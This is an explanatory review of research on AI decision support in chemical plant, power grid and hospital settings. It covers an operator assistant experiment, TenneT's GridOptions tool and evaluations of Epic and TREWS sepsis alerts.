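*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral students and a few professors. After about an hour of training, each person ran the simulated plant alone through three faults, which took 15 to 18 minutes each. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant.

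The team divided the volunteers equally among four "human-in-the-loop configurations", in which a person makes every decision. The first group had unprioritised alarms, all shown in white, and instructions on paper. The second also had paper instructions, but its alarms were yellow, orange or red according to priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen instructions, and the fourth had both of these and the assistant.

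In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, which included an alarm flood, a temperature control failed and adjusting it by hand did not help. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while someone went to repair the fault.

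Participants without prioritised alarms rated the help they got in telling priorities apart at 2.2 to 2.8 out of 5, against 4.1 to 4.4 in the second group. Low ratings are expected from people who had no such help, so their behaviour is better evidence. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that they reacted more slowly, opened more screens than necessary and acknowledged more alarms. Some followed the instructions for the wrong alarm because they did not know which one mattered most. The paper gives no figures for these differences, so it supports prioritisation but does not show how much it helps.

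Moving the instructions from paper to screen made no clear difference to how useful participants found them. The analysis included 21 people per group. The paper group gave slightly higher ratings in all three scenarios, but these differences could be due to chance. The ratings don't show which format led to fewer mistakes.

### Faster responses but similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 participants who had only the on-screen instructions with 25 who also had the assistant. The table shows average times for 21 people in each group. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect.

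| Scenario and action | Without assistant | With assistant | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: first switch to manual control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | below 0.01 |
| 1: correct adjustment | 339 seconds | 259 seconds | 0.07 |
| 2: first switch to manual control | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | below 0.01 |
| 2: correct adjustment | 361 seconds | 155 seconds | below 0.01 |
| 3: first switch to manual control | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.14 |
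| 3: correct adjustment | 788 seconds | 680 seconds | 0.08 |

The assistant made people much faster in the two simpler scenarios, but this may be due to its early warning rather than its advice. It could detect a fault before any alarm sounded, which gave its users a head start of up to several minutes. A plain message that the nitrogen flow was too low might have saved much of the same time. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to give both groups the early warning and only one of them the advice.

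Acting sooner also did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, scored how each run ended, from a safe plant to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, and found almost the same results in both groups. In the alarm flood, the assistant's users became less accurate and reported a higher workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend the assistant for situations where operators are short of time, but it helped least in the scenario that best fits that description.

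Abbas and colleagues propose a different remedy for floods, in which the system asks the operator for permission to take over when it predicts that the operator is about to fail. They trained another model on the experiment's logs to make this prediction, and it was right 95.8% of the time in the third scenario. They have not yet tested it on new participants during a live run, and the request to take over would reach operators when they are least able to judge it.

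### Workload, awareness and errors

The claim that the assistant reduced workload is weakly supported. Participants rated six aspects of their workload after each scenario, and the overall score hardly differed between the groups. Only frustration was clearly lower with the assistant. Its users also had a somewhat lower heart rate, but this comparison covered just 31 people and the result was borderline.

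The effect on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, is more worrying. The two groups did not differ in how they rated their own awareness. The researchers also asked three questions while the plant was running and scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the assistant's users did significantly worse overall. Abbas and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that awareness increased.

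Part of this gap may come from the questions, because participants without the assistant had to explain which alarm to check first, while its users had to explain what the assistant was for. The researchers who scored the answers also knew who had the assistant. But both groups had to answer the same last question, about what would now change in the plant and why, and the assistant's users scored lower on that too. They apparently carried out the right steps with less understanding of what those steps would do, which would matter if the advice were wrong.

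Amazu and colleagues observed that several participants did not notice the assistant's suggestions at first and others skipped steps. Many preferred the on-screen instructions and turned to the assistant only when they were running out of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and then stopped using the assistant. During the flood, the supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none managed to. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because it was the same blue as the button for closing a window.

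The team advises holding suggestions back until the operator asks for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. That might protect their understanding of the plant, but it would also remove the early warning that probably accounts for much of the gain in speed. The team has not tested this version.

### How far students can stand in for experienced operators

The experiment may overstate the benefit, because a student with an hour's training has much more to gain from step-by-step advice than an operator who has run the same plant for ten years. Professionals may also be less willing to take the advice, and would gain little if they ignored it. Abbas and colleagues closely compared six users of the assistant. The one most familiar with the industry relied on the on-screen instructions, while the least familiar followed the assistant, but six people are too few to establish a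 pattern.

The simulation also left out much of what makes alarms hard to handle. Participants knew that something was about to go wrong, whereas the staff at Marshall had seen years of leak alarms with harmless explanations. Alarm fatigue also had little chance to develop in an hour. Participants worked alone, so the experiment could not show how a colleague might correct an operator's mistake or, as at Marshall, talk an operator out of a correct suspicion.

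The assistant had an easier task than it would in a real plant. Its designers chose the three faults in advance and built it to recognise them. For the third fault, they considered it impractical to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for that fault alone. The experiment therefore cannot show what the assistant would recommend in an unfamiliar emergency, or whether operators would notice that its advice was wrong.

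Research on nuclear control rooms has also relied on students. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event. They made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster. The students had backgrounds similar to those of newly hired nuclear operators and had to pass a qualification test first, so the result is more relevant to training new staff than to supporting an experienced crew.

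## Power grid control rooms: AI that offers options instead of one answer

The assistant in the formaldehyde experiment gave its users one list of steps, and they apparently followed it with less understanding of the plant. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions that instead shows operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. The operators choose one or none.

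### Overloads that have not happened yet

Operators cannot send electricity down a chosen line. It spreads across every available path, and each line can carry only so much before it overheats. If a line fails, its power shifts to the other lines at once. Operators therefore try to keep the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it would stay within its limits after the loss of any single piece of equipment. Suppose two identical lines each carry 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one failed, the other would carry 120 megawatts, so an operator would treat the lines as loaded to 120% and act before either failed.

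One remedy is redispatch, paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Another is to change the connections inside substations, where lines meet at thick conductors called busbars. Opening the switch that couples two busbars splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes. This costs very little, but operators have a huge number of combinations to choose from, and relieving one line can overload another.

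Operators may have a whole evening to find a remedy or only a few minutes. In 2003, North American rules gave them at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after finding it insecure, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on that year's blackout.

### The 2003 blackout and an alarm that failed silently

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and part of Canada. The task force that investigated the blackout modeled the grid as it stood at 3:05 p.m. and simulated more than 800 possible failures. The grid could have withstood any one of them. But after the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost a high-voltage line between the Harding and Chamberlin substations, two of those failures would have pushed several other lines past their emergency limits, and operators could not have made the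 grid secure again within 30 minutes.

Three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know because their control-room alarm had stopped working. They therefore "took no action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. About 50 million people lost power.

As at Guam, the operators could not tell whether the warning system had failed or there was nothing to warn about. The 30-minute rule did not help because the time limit started only when somebody found the problem. A display showing when the software last checked the grid, or a second program that raises an alarm if the first one stops, would at least make such a failure visible.

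A working alarm might not have been enough. In its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry body that wrote the operating rules, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. The task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* criticises FirstEnergy for having no effective way to analyse the effects of the next failure. Three months before the blackout, a neighbouring utility had shown FirstEnergy that nine different pairs of failures would probably cause voltage to collapse across northeast Ohio. The two companies found no change in connections or procedures that would help that summer. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* summarises the final report as finding that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area. Its operators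 therefore needed both a warning and a set of workable responses.

### How GridOptions searches for plans

GridOptions deals with the second need. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. Co-author Jan Viebahn of TenneT helped develop GridOptions, and his other papers more cautiously call it one of the first.

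The first version covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the flow of power. Operators there can rearrange nine substations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the search, which produces a plan for every hour of the next day:

1. The program calculates the loading of the lines for every permitted arrangement of the substations, hour by hour, and repeats this for the loss of each piece of equipment. It uses a simplified calculation because the full one would take too long.
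2. It discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
3. It joins the remaining arrangements into day-long plans and looks for those with the lowest "cost". This is a weighted sum of the normal loading, the loading after a failure and three measures of how much switching and complexity a plan involves. The program repeats the search with many random sets of weights.
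4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and keeps a few good ones from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total.
5. It checks these with the full calculation, in the same simulation program that operators already use.

The "AI" in these steps is a systematic search that uses no machine learning. The developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions.

The weights matter because no plan is best in every respect. Suppose plan A keeps the highest loading down to 80% but needs five switching times, while plan B needs only one but reaches 95%. A simplified cost would be

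cost = *w* × (loading ÷ 10) + (1 − *w*) × (number of switching times).

If *w* is 0.9, plan A scores 7.7 and plan B scores 8.65, so A is better (lower is better). If *w* is 0.5, A scores 6.5 and B scores 5.25, so B is better. A program that recommends one plan needs a value of *w* set in advance. GridOptions can show both plans and leave the choice to an operator, who may know, for example, that a storm is coming or that a switch tends to stick.

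Minimizing a weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Plan C, with a loading of 88% and three switching times, never has the lowest sum, whatever the value of *w*. GridOptions keeps several of the best plans for each set of weights, so C could still appear on the list.

### How many options are worth showing

A later TenneT study, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a search can miss. It covers one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With all the busbar couplers closed, the loading after the worst single failure would have reached 144%. Each hour had roughly 20,000 to 39,000 available arrangements, giving more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans for the day.

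The team's method uses the fact that operators rarely want to switch. A plan with five switching times divides the day into six blocks, and there are only 33,649 ways to do that. For each block, the program can look up the arrangement with the lowest peak loading. Within limits on switching and complexity, this finds every plan for which no alternative is at least as good on all counts and better on at least one. The search found about 164 million such plans, but they had only 83 different combinations of loading, complexity, switching and time away from the normal arrangement. Once the loadings were ready, the search took less than three minutes.

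The team also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans. It found 9 of the 83 combinations and no plan that kept the loading below 100%, although a single switch could have done so. An operator who saw only its results would have concluded that switching could not solve the problem. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions, so this study does not show how many good plans GridOptions misses.

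### What the operator sees

GridOptions first shows the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed. Operators prefer this plan when it is safe. A table gives the highest loading for each hour, both with all equipment working and after the worst failure. It also shows how many substations to switch and how many couplers to open. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds.

The operator finds the overloaded hours in the first table and opens a second table to see which lines are affected. The operator then adds alternative plans to the first table and checks them the same way. Finally, the operator can open a drawing of each substation that shows which switches to change. In one published example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in every hour but one. The developers report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines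 by 10–20%.

Overriding GridOptions takes no effort, as with the formaldehyde assistant. GridOptions is at about level 3 on the ten-level scale of automation, meaning the computer narrows the choice to a few options.

The first version that TenneT put into use gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of searching for new ones every day. The developers found that a new set each day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The calculations could also keep them waiting too long. The shortlist is to be updated about once a month after discussion with the operators. Each day, the program calculates how these familiar plans would perform on the next day's forecast. This makes comparison quicker, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

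### The argument for evaluative AI

The developers describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", a term from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023). An evaluative system gives the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any of them, whereas most decision-support systems recommend an answer and then explain why it is right. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions down to three. If a doctor suspects one of them, the tool lists the signs that support it, such as the lesion's colour, and those that count against it, such as an irregular shape.

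Miller argues that a recommendation causes two opposite errors. Some people fixate on it and stop looking for alternatives, so they follow it even when it is wrong. This is over-reliance, the first form of automation bias. Others distrust the system and reject good advice, which is under-reliance. An explanation may not help in either case, because it justifies the system's answer and people often give it little attention. Without a recommendation, people have nothing to accept or reject automatically, and they have a reason to look at the evidence.

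Miller also argues that this suits experts, who quickly form an idea of what is wrong and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

GridOptions only partly fits this description. It shows the strengths and weaknesses of each plan, but the operator chooses from plans the program has already selected. In Miller's version, the operator could propose a plan and ask what was wrong with it. The developers list interactive calculations of this kind as a future extension.

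All the options also depend on the same grid model and forecast. If the forecast underestimates the wind, every plan may look safer than it is, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

### Does it reduce both kinds of error?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who had to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price range:

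weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the price is in this range) ÷ P(feature, if it is not) ].

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 15% of the others. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is positive, so good construction counts in favour of a high price. A feature with a ratio below 1 would have a negative logarithm and count against a high price.

One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it, while a second group saw only that evidence. The third, evaluative group saw the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, also without a prediction. Each person judged 12 houses, and the software was wrong about six of them.

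| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The experiment supports half of Miller's claim. Compared with a recommendation, the evaluative display greatly reduced over-reliance but slightly increased under-reliance. Which is better depends on how often the software is right. If *a* is its accuracy and people's behaviour stays the same, the evaluative display prevents 21 errors for every 100 wrong predictions and adds 7 for every 100 right ones. It comes out ahead only when

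21 × (1 − *a*) > 7 × *a*,

which means an accuracy below 75%. Even this is generous, because people who disagreed with a wrong prediction could still pick another wrong price. In the experiment the software was right only half the time, which favoured the evaluative display. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the same figures would favour a plain recommendation, though people might also behave differently with a better system.

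The most common objection is that weighing evidence takes more time and effort. Miller accepts that it will probably increase mental load and recommends the approach for infrequent, important decisions where people have time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. The house-price experiment found no significant difference in time taken, but its participants had only three options and faced no emergency.

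Evidence can also mislead. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone with the evaluative display chose "medium", although the right answer was "high".

### GridOptions with its own users

TenneT's operators are a more relevant group, but the researchers asked them different questions. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators needed no help, and the other four finished with some. The eight operators gave AI tools a moderate trust score of 69 out of 100.

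Three of the operators then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks. They rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload. This is some evidence against the objection about effort, but the researchers had picked two of the three because they did well in the first test. The operators were also not under pressure, and the study had no comparison group that received a single recommendation.

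The evaluation does not test Miller's claim about reliance, because the tool never offered the operators a poor set of plans. The researchers suggest such a test as a next step. They also observed that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to change. Skipping the drawings saves time when the shortlist is familiar, but an operator could miss a mistake if a plan had changed.

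### Warnings when the assistant is unsure

GridOptions gives the operator plans to compare even when the choice is easy. Marot and colleagues, at the French grid operator RTE and elsewhere, have proposed an assistant that takes up less of the operator's attention. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it, the assistant sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions, so that the operator can step in before the situation gets out of control. The assistant should also explain its incorrect actions to help operators learn when to trust it.

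An early warning would give operators time to catch up before they take over, but it works only if the assistant's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it handles 1,000 situations and makes a mistake in 50. If its confidence is low in 40 of those 50, and also in 60 situations it would have handled correctly, the operator gets 100 warnings, of which 40 are useful. The other 10 mistakes come without a warning, so the operator has little reason to check them. Setting the confidence level that triggers a warning involves the same trade-off between missed mistakes and false alarms as any other alert threshold.

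An assistant could combine the two designs by offering a single suggestion for routine congestion and a full comparison when its confidence is low. The operator would still need some way, such as spot checks, to catch mistakes it makes with high confidence.

### Dividing the work according to the time available

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) argue that the right division of work between operators and AI changes as a problem gets closer. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. Operators have time a day ahead but face an uncertain weather forecast, while in real time they know what is wrong but have to act quickly.

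| | Day ahead | Same day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Goal | Groups of plans for different forecasts | Several plans to use in stages | One plan to carry out now |
| Operator's work | Identify patterns of congestion | Set priorities, compare and develop plans | Narrow the search and carry out the plan |
| AI's work | Search across possible forecasts | Search within the operator's conditions | Search quickly |

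In the paper's real-time example, a piece of equipment fails and the software warns that the grid is insecure. The operator looks at the existing plans, then asks for a new search limited to one region and less than five minutes. The software shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator picks one. A five-minute search would use a sixth of the 30 minutes operators had under the 2003 rules.

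The day before, the operator might instead ask for plans for two forecasts and have the software test each plan against the other forecast. A plan that works for both is worth keeping, but the operator can wait for better information before using it. Using two forecasts also addresses the problem of options that all depend on one.

The proposal is consistent with Miller's advice to use evaluative AI when there is time. It is weakest in real time, when operators have the least chance to notice a bad plan. Preparing plans earlier would help, because operators could then choose one they already know. Koster and colleagues have designed a screen for this, but their paper reports no test of whether it improves operators' decisions.

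Some tasks are too fast or frequent for anyone to compare options. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid uses an AI tool to help keep supply and demand in balance. The tool determines how much reserve power, called control energy, the grid needs and activates it automatically. Swissgrid's operators keep an overview but do not approve each activation.

### What operators say about new tools

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators saw automation as essential because balancing the grid now takes more active work, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Earlier experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant. Fifteen volunteers cannot represent all Nordic operators, but their complaint about too many tools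 fits what researchers have seen elsewhere.

In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) studied the control room of the Australian Energy Market Operator, where each workstation has seven main screens. The Monash University team used eye-tracking glasses to follow two operators through training scenarios. One operator spent two and a half minutes investigating an alarm, moving between the alarm list, a diagram of the grid, a market program and the control system. If an alarm came every ten minutes, a rate the process industry considers acceptable, investigations of this length would take up a quarter of the operator's time.

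The Monash report concludes that operators have to piece together information from poorly connected programs with inconsistent designs. This adds to their mental load and makes decisions harder, especially in an emergency. The report offers 25 guidelines for clearer displays, including ones that explain AI output.

The time operators spend comparing plans in GridOptions therefore includes the work of fitting one more program in with the rest. The three TenneT operators who rated its usability were slightly less positive about how well it was integrated than about its other qualities. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) also describes TenneT's operators searching for remedies across scattered tools when forecasts are wrong. The problem is common in the industry. NESO, which operates the British grid, reviewed tools for rearranging grid connections and found their user interfaces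 underdeveloped for control rooms.

### How much of the evidence comes from live operation

Very little of the evidence comes from operators using these tools in live control rooms. TenneT has put GridOptions into real use, and researchers have watched operators at work in the Netherlands and Australia. But the TenneT evaluation used set tasks, the Australian eye-tracking took place in training, and the only experiment that measured reliance was about house prices. The 10–20% reduction in loading was calculated from forecasts, and Groeneveld and colleagues ran their search on stored data from a single day.

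The studies do not report how often TenneT's operators use a plan from the list, how often they reject every plan, or what happens to the lines afterwards. The developers have proposed checking plans against grid measurements once the day is over. Recording those results alongside the operators' choices could show whether operators had rejected good plans or accepted bad ones.

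## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: where the threshold is set

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years and recorded what happened to the patients, while grid operators have only recently begun to use AI advice in live control rooms. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It kills about 11 million people a year (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). Treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 5,072 patients in which delays of 100 minutes for fluids and 125 minutes for antibiotics were associated with more deaths.

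### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model caught only 33% of the cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but in only 183 of them the patient had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check 38 patients for each one the alert could have helped them treat sooner.

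Epic blamed the threshold, which the researchers had set at 6 out of 100. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a low threshold suits a rapid response team, whose job is to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. But the model missed two-thirds of cases at 6, and it would have missed more at a higher threshold.

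The model also relied on information that came too late to be useful. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate mainly because the evaluation included predictions made after doctors had begun tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

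Researchers also disagreed about which patients had sepsis. At Prisma Health in South Carolina, the same model caught 86% of cases at a threshold of 5, but the researchers there identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says it is imprecise to define sepsis by billing codes alone. A code entered for a whole stay also does not show whether the alert came before or after doctors knew the patient had sepsis.

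### One model, four thresholds

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had all retrained it.

Wong and colleagues mainly measured accuracy by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC does not depend on any threshold, they also worked out which threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of cases.

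| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Other visits wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

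The second version did better than the first at every site. The first had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The second version remained fairly accurate, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis).

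But no single threshold would suit all four. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, it would have caught more cases but also flagged more patients without sepsis. One reason is that, after the retraining, a score of 20 may not mean the same thing at Michigan as at Emory.

The patients also differ. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are harder to tell apart from a patient's other problems. Michigan's data came from a large referral hospital with complicated cases and long stays. A typical patient there received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, and each score is another chance for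 a false alert.

Even with its own threshold, a hospital cannot assume that its alerts will be as reliable as another hospital's. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis than at Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. At Michigan, 13% of flagged visits involved sepsis, half the share at Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at Michigan as at Oregon, the share would have been about 19%, so the lower rate of sepsis explains roughly half of the gap.

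The 60% target was also only a yardstick for comparing the sites, and the cost rule could put a hospital's threshold higher or lower.

The study's 60% detection rate is also based on only some of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless the result of a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without such a result. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it warns staff about only 42% of all cases.

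Alerts can also influence the records researchers use to judge them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case can be counted as sepsis, which makes the alert appear correct. The researchers found no overall rise in recorded sepsis after the second version went live, which suggests this effect was small. Running the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did at Mass General Brigham, avoids the problem.

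### Counting patients or counting predictions

The table counts each visit once, however many alerts it produced. Suppose a patient arrives on Monday morning, scores above the threshold for two hours and then improves, but develops sepsis on Wednesday evening after another high score. The table counts this visit as one success, but if each prediction were counted separately, Monday's eight high scores (one every 15 minutes) would all be false alerts, because no sepsis followed within the next few hours.

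Wong and colleagues also counted this way, using the same thresholds. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. Staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient about to develop it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that the researchers at Michigan had put this number at 109 for the first version.

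Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when they evaluated each prediction instead of each patient. They argue that the usual per-patient method is biased as well as less detailed. It uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, leaving out earlier false alerts, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so there was less time for a false alert.

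The drop was smaller in the study by Wong and colleagues, where the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Tuttle and colleagues used a version not retrained on local records. They also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which is a harder test. Most sepsis develops soon after arrival, so a model can do well in a pooled comparison partly by giving new arrivals higher scores.

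The right count depends on what the hospital wants staff to do when an alert fires. If the alert adds the patient to a watch list for the rest of the stay, one early alert may be enough, and counting by visit makes sense. If the alert calls a nurse to the bedside at once, the hospital needs to know how often sepsis follows within hours.

### What happens when repeats are silenced

Hospitals can reduce repeat alerts by suppressing further alerts about a patient for a fixed time. Wong and colleagues simulated suppressing alerts for eight hours after each one and found that this greatly reduced the total. Most of the remaining alerts were still false, because suppressing repeats does not make the model more accurate.

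Silencing the system after an alert can also hide a later alert that staff need. If a false alert at 10 a.m. silences the system until 6 p.m. and the patient starts to deteriorate at 2 p.m., staff will get no alert for four hours. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour silence reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alerts, so the silence tended to cover the hours when a warning would have been useful.

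The simulation may overstate the danger because it leaves out what staff do after the first alert. A nurse who examines a patient at 10 a.m. may watch that patient more closely for the rest of the day. But a timer silences the next alert even if the nurse ignored the first one. A safer rule would start the silence only after someone has assessed the patient, and end it early if the score rises sharply.

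### TREWS: asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss

Johns Hopkins University developed a sepsis alert system called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) and introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland, starting in 2018. All five used the same model, but the developers set each hospital's alert threshold so that the system would have caught 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases.

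TREWS alerts clinicians without interrupting them, by putting an icon next to the patient's name in the electronic record. Clicking the icon opens a page with the factors behind the alert, the estimated risk of severe sepsis and death, and the treatments already under way. The page prompts the clinician to record whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on to a doctor.

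Clinicians could ignore the icon, but they evaluated 89% of the alerts, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe.

Clinicians' judgement made the alerts considerably more reliable. About 25% of the patients TREWS flagged met the researchers' definition of sepsis in a later check of the records, compared with about 51% of those whose alerts clinicians confirmed. But clinicians dismissed or failed to confirm 29% of the evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis. They were more likely to dismiss these alerts if the patient lacked typical symptoms or if the alert came in the evening or at night.

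TREWS's high response rate may be partly due to its accuracy, since it flagged fewer than 7% of visits but caught 82% of sepsis cases. The figures depend on which patients researchers include. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower sensitivity of 71% for patients who were not already on antibiotics, with 16.7% of alerts correct. Clinicians also showed signs of fatigue, as they were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours.

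### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that, among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also received antibiotics sooner, with a median time from alert to first order that was 1.85 hours shorter, after adjustment, than for patients whose alerts staff dismissed or left unanswered.

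Earlier antibiotics are a plausible reason for fewer deaths, but patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, possibly based on factors that also affect survival. They tended to dismiss alerts about patients with more severe acute illness, whose many problems could hide sepsis. A doctor who confirms an alert at once may already have suspected sepsis and been about to treat it. Freethink also notes that a late response may mean the team was overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert.

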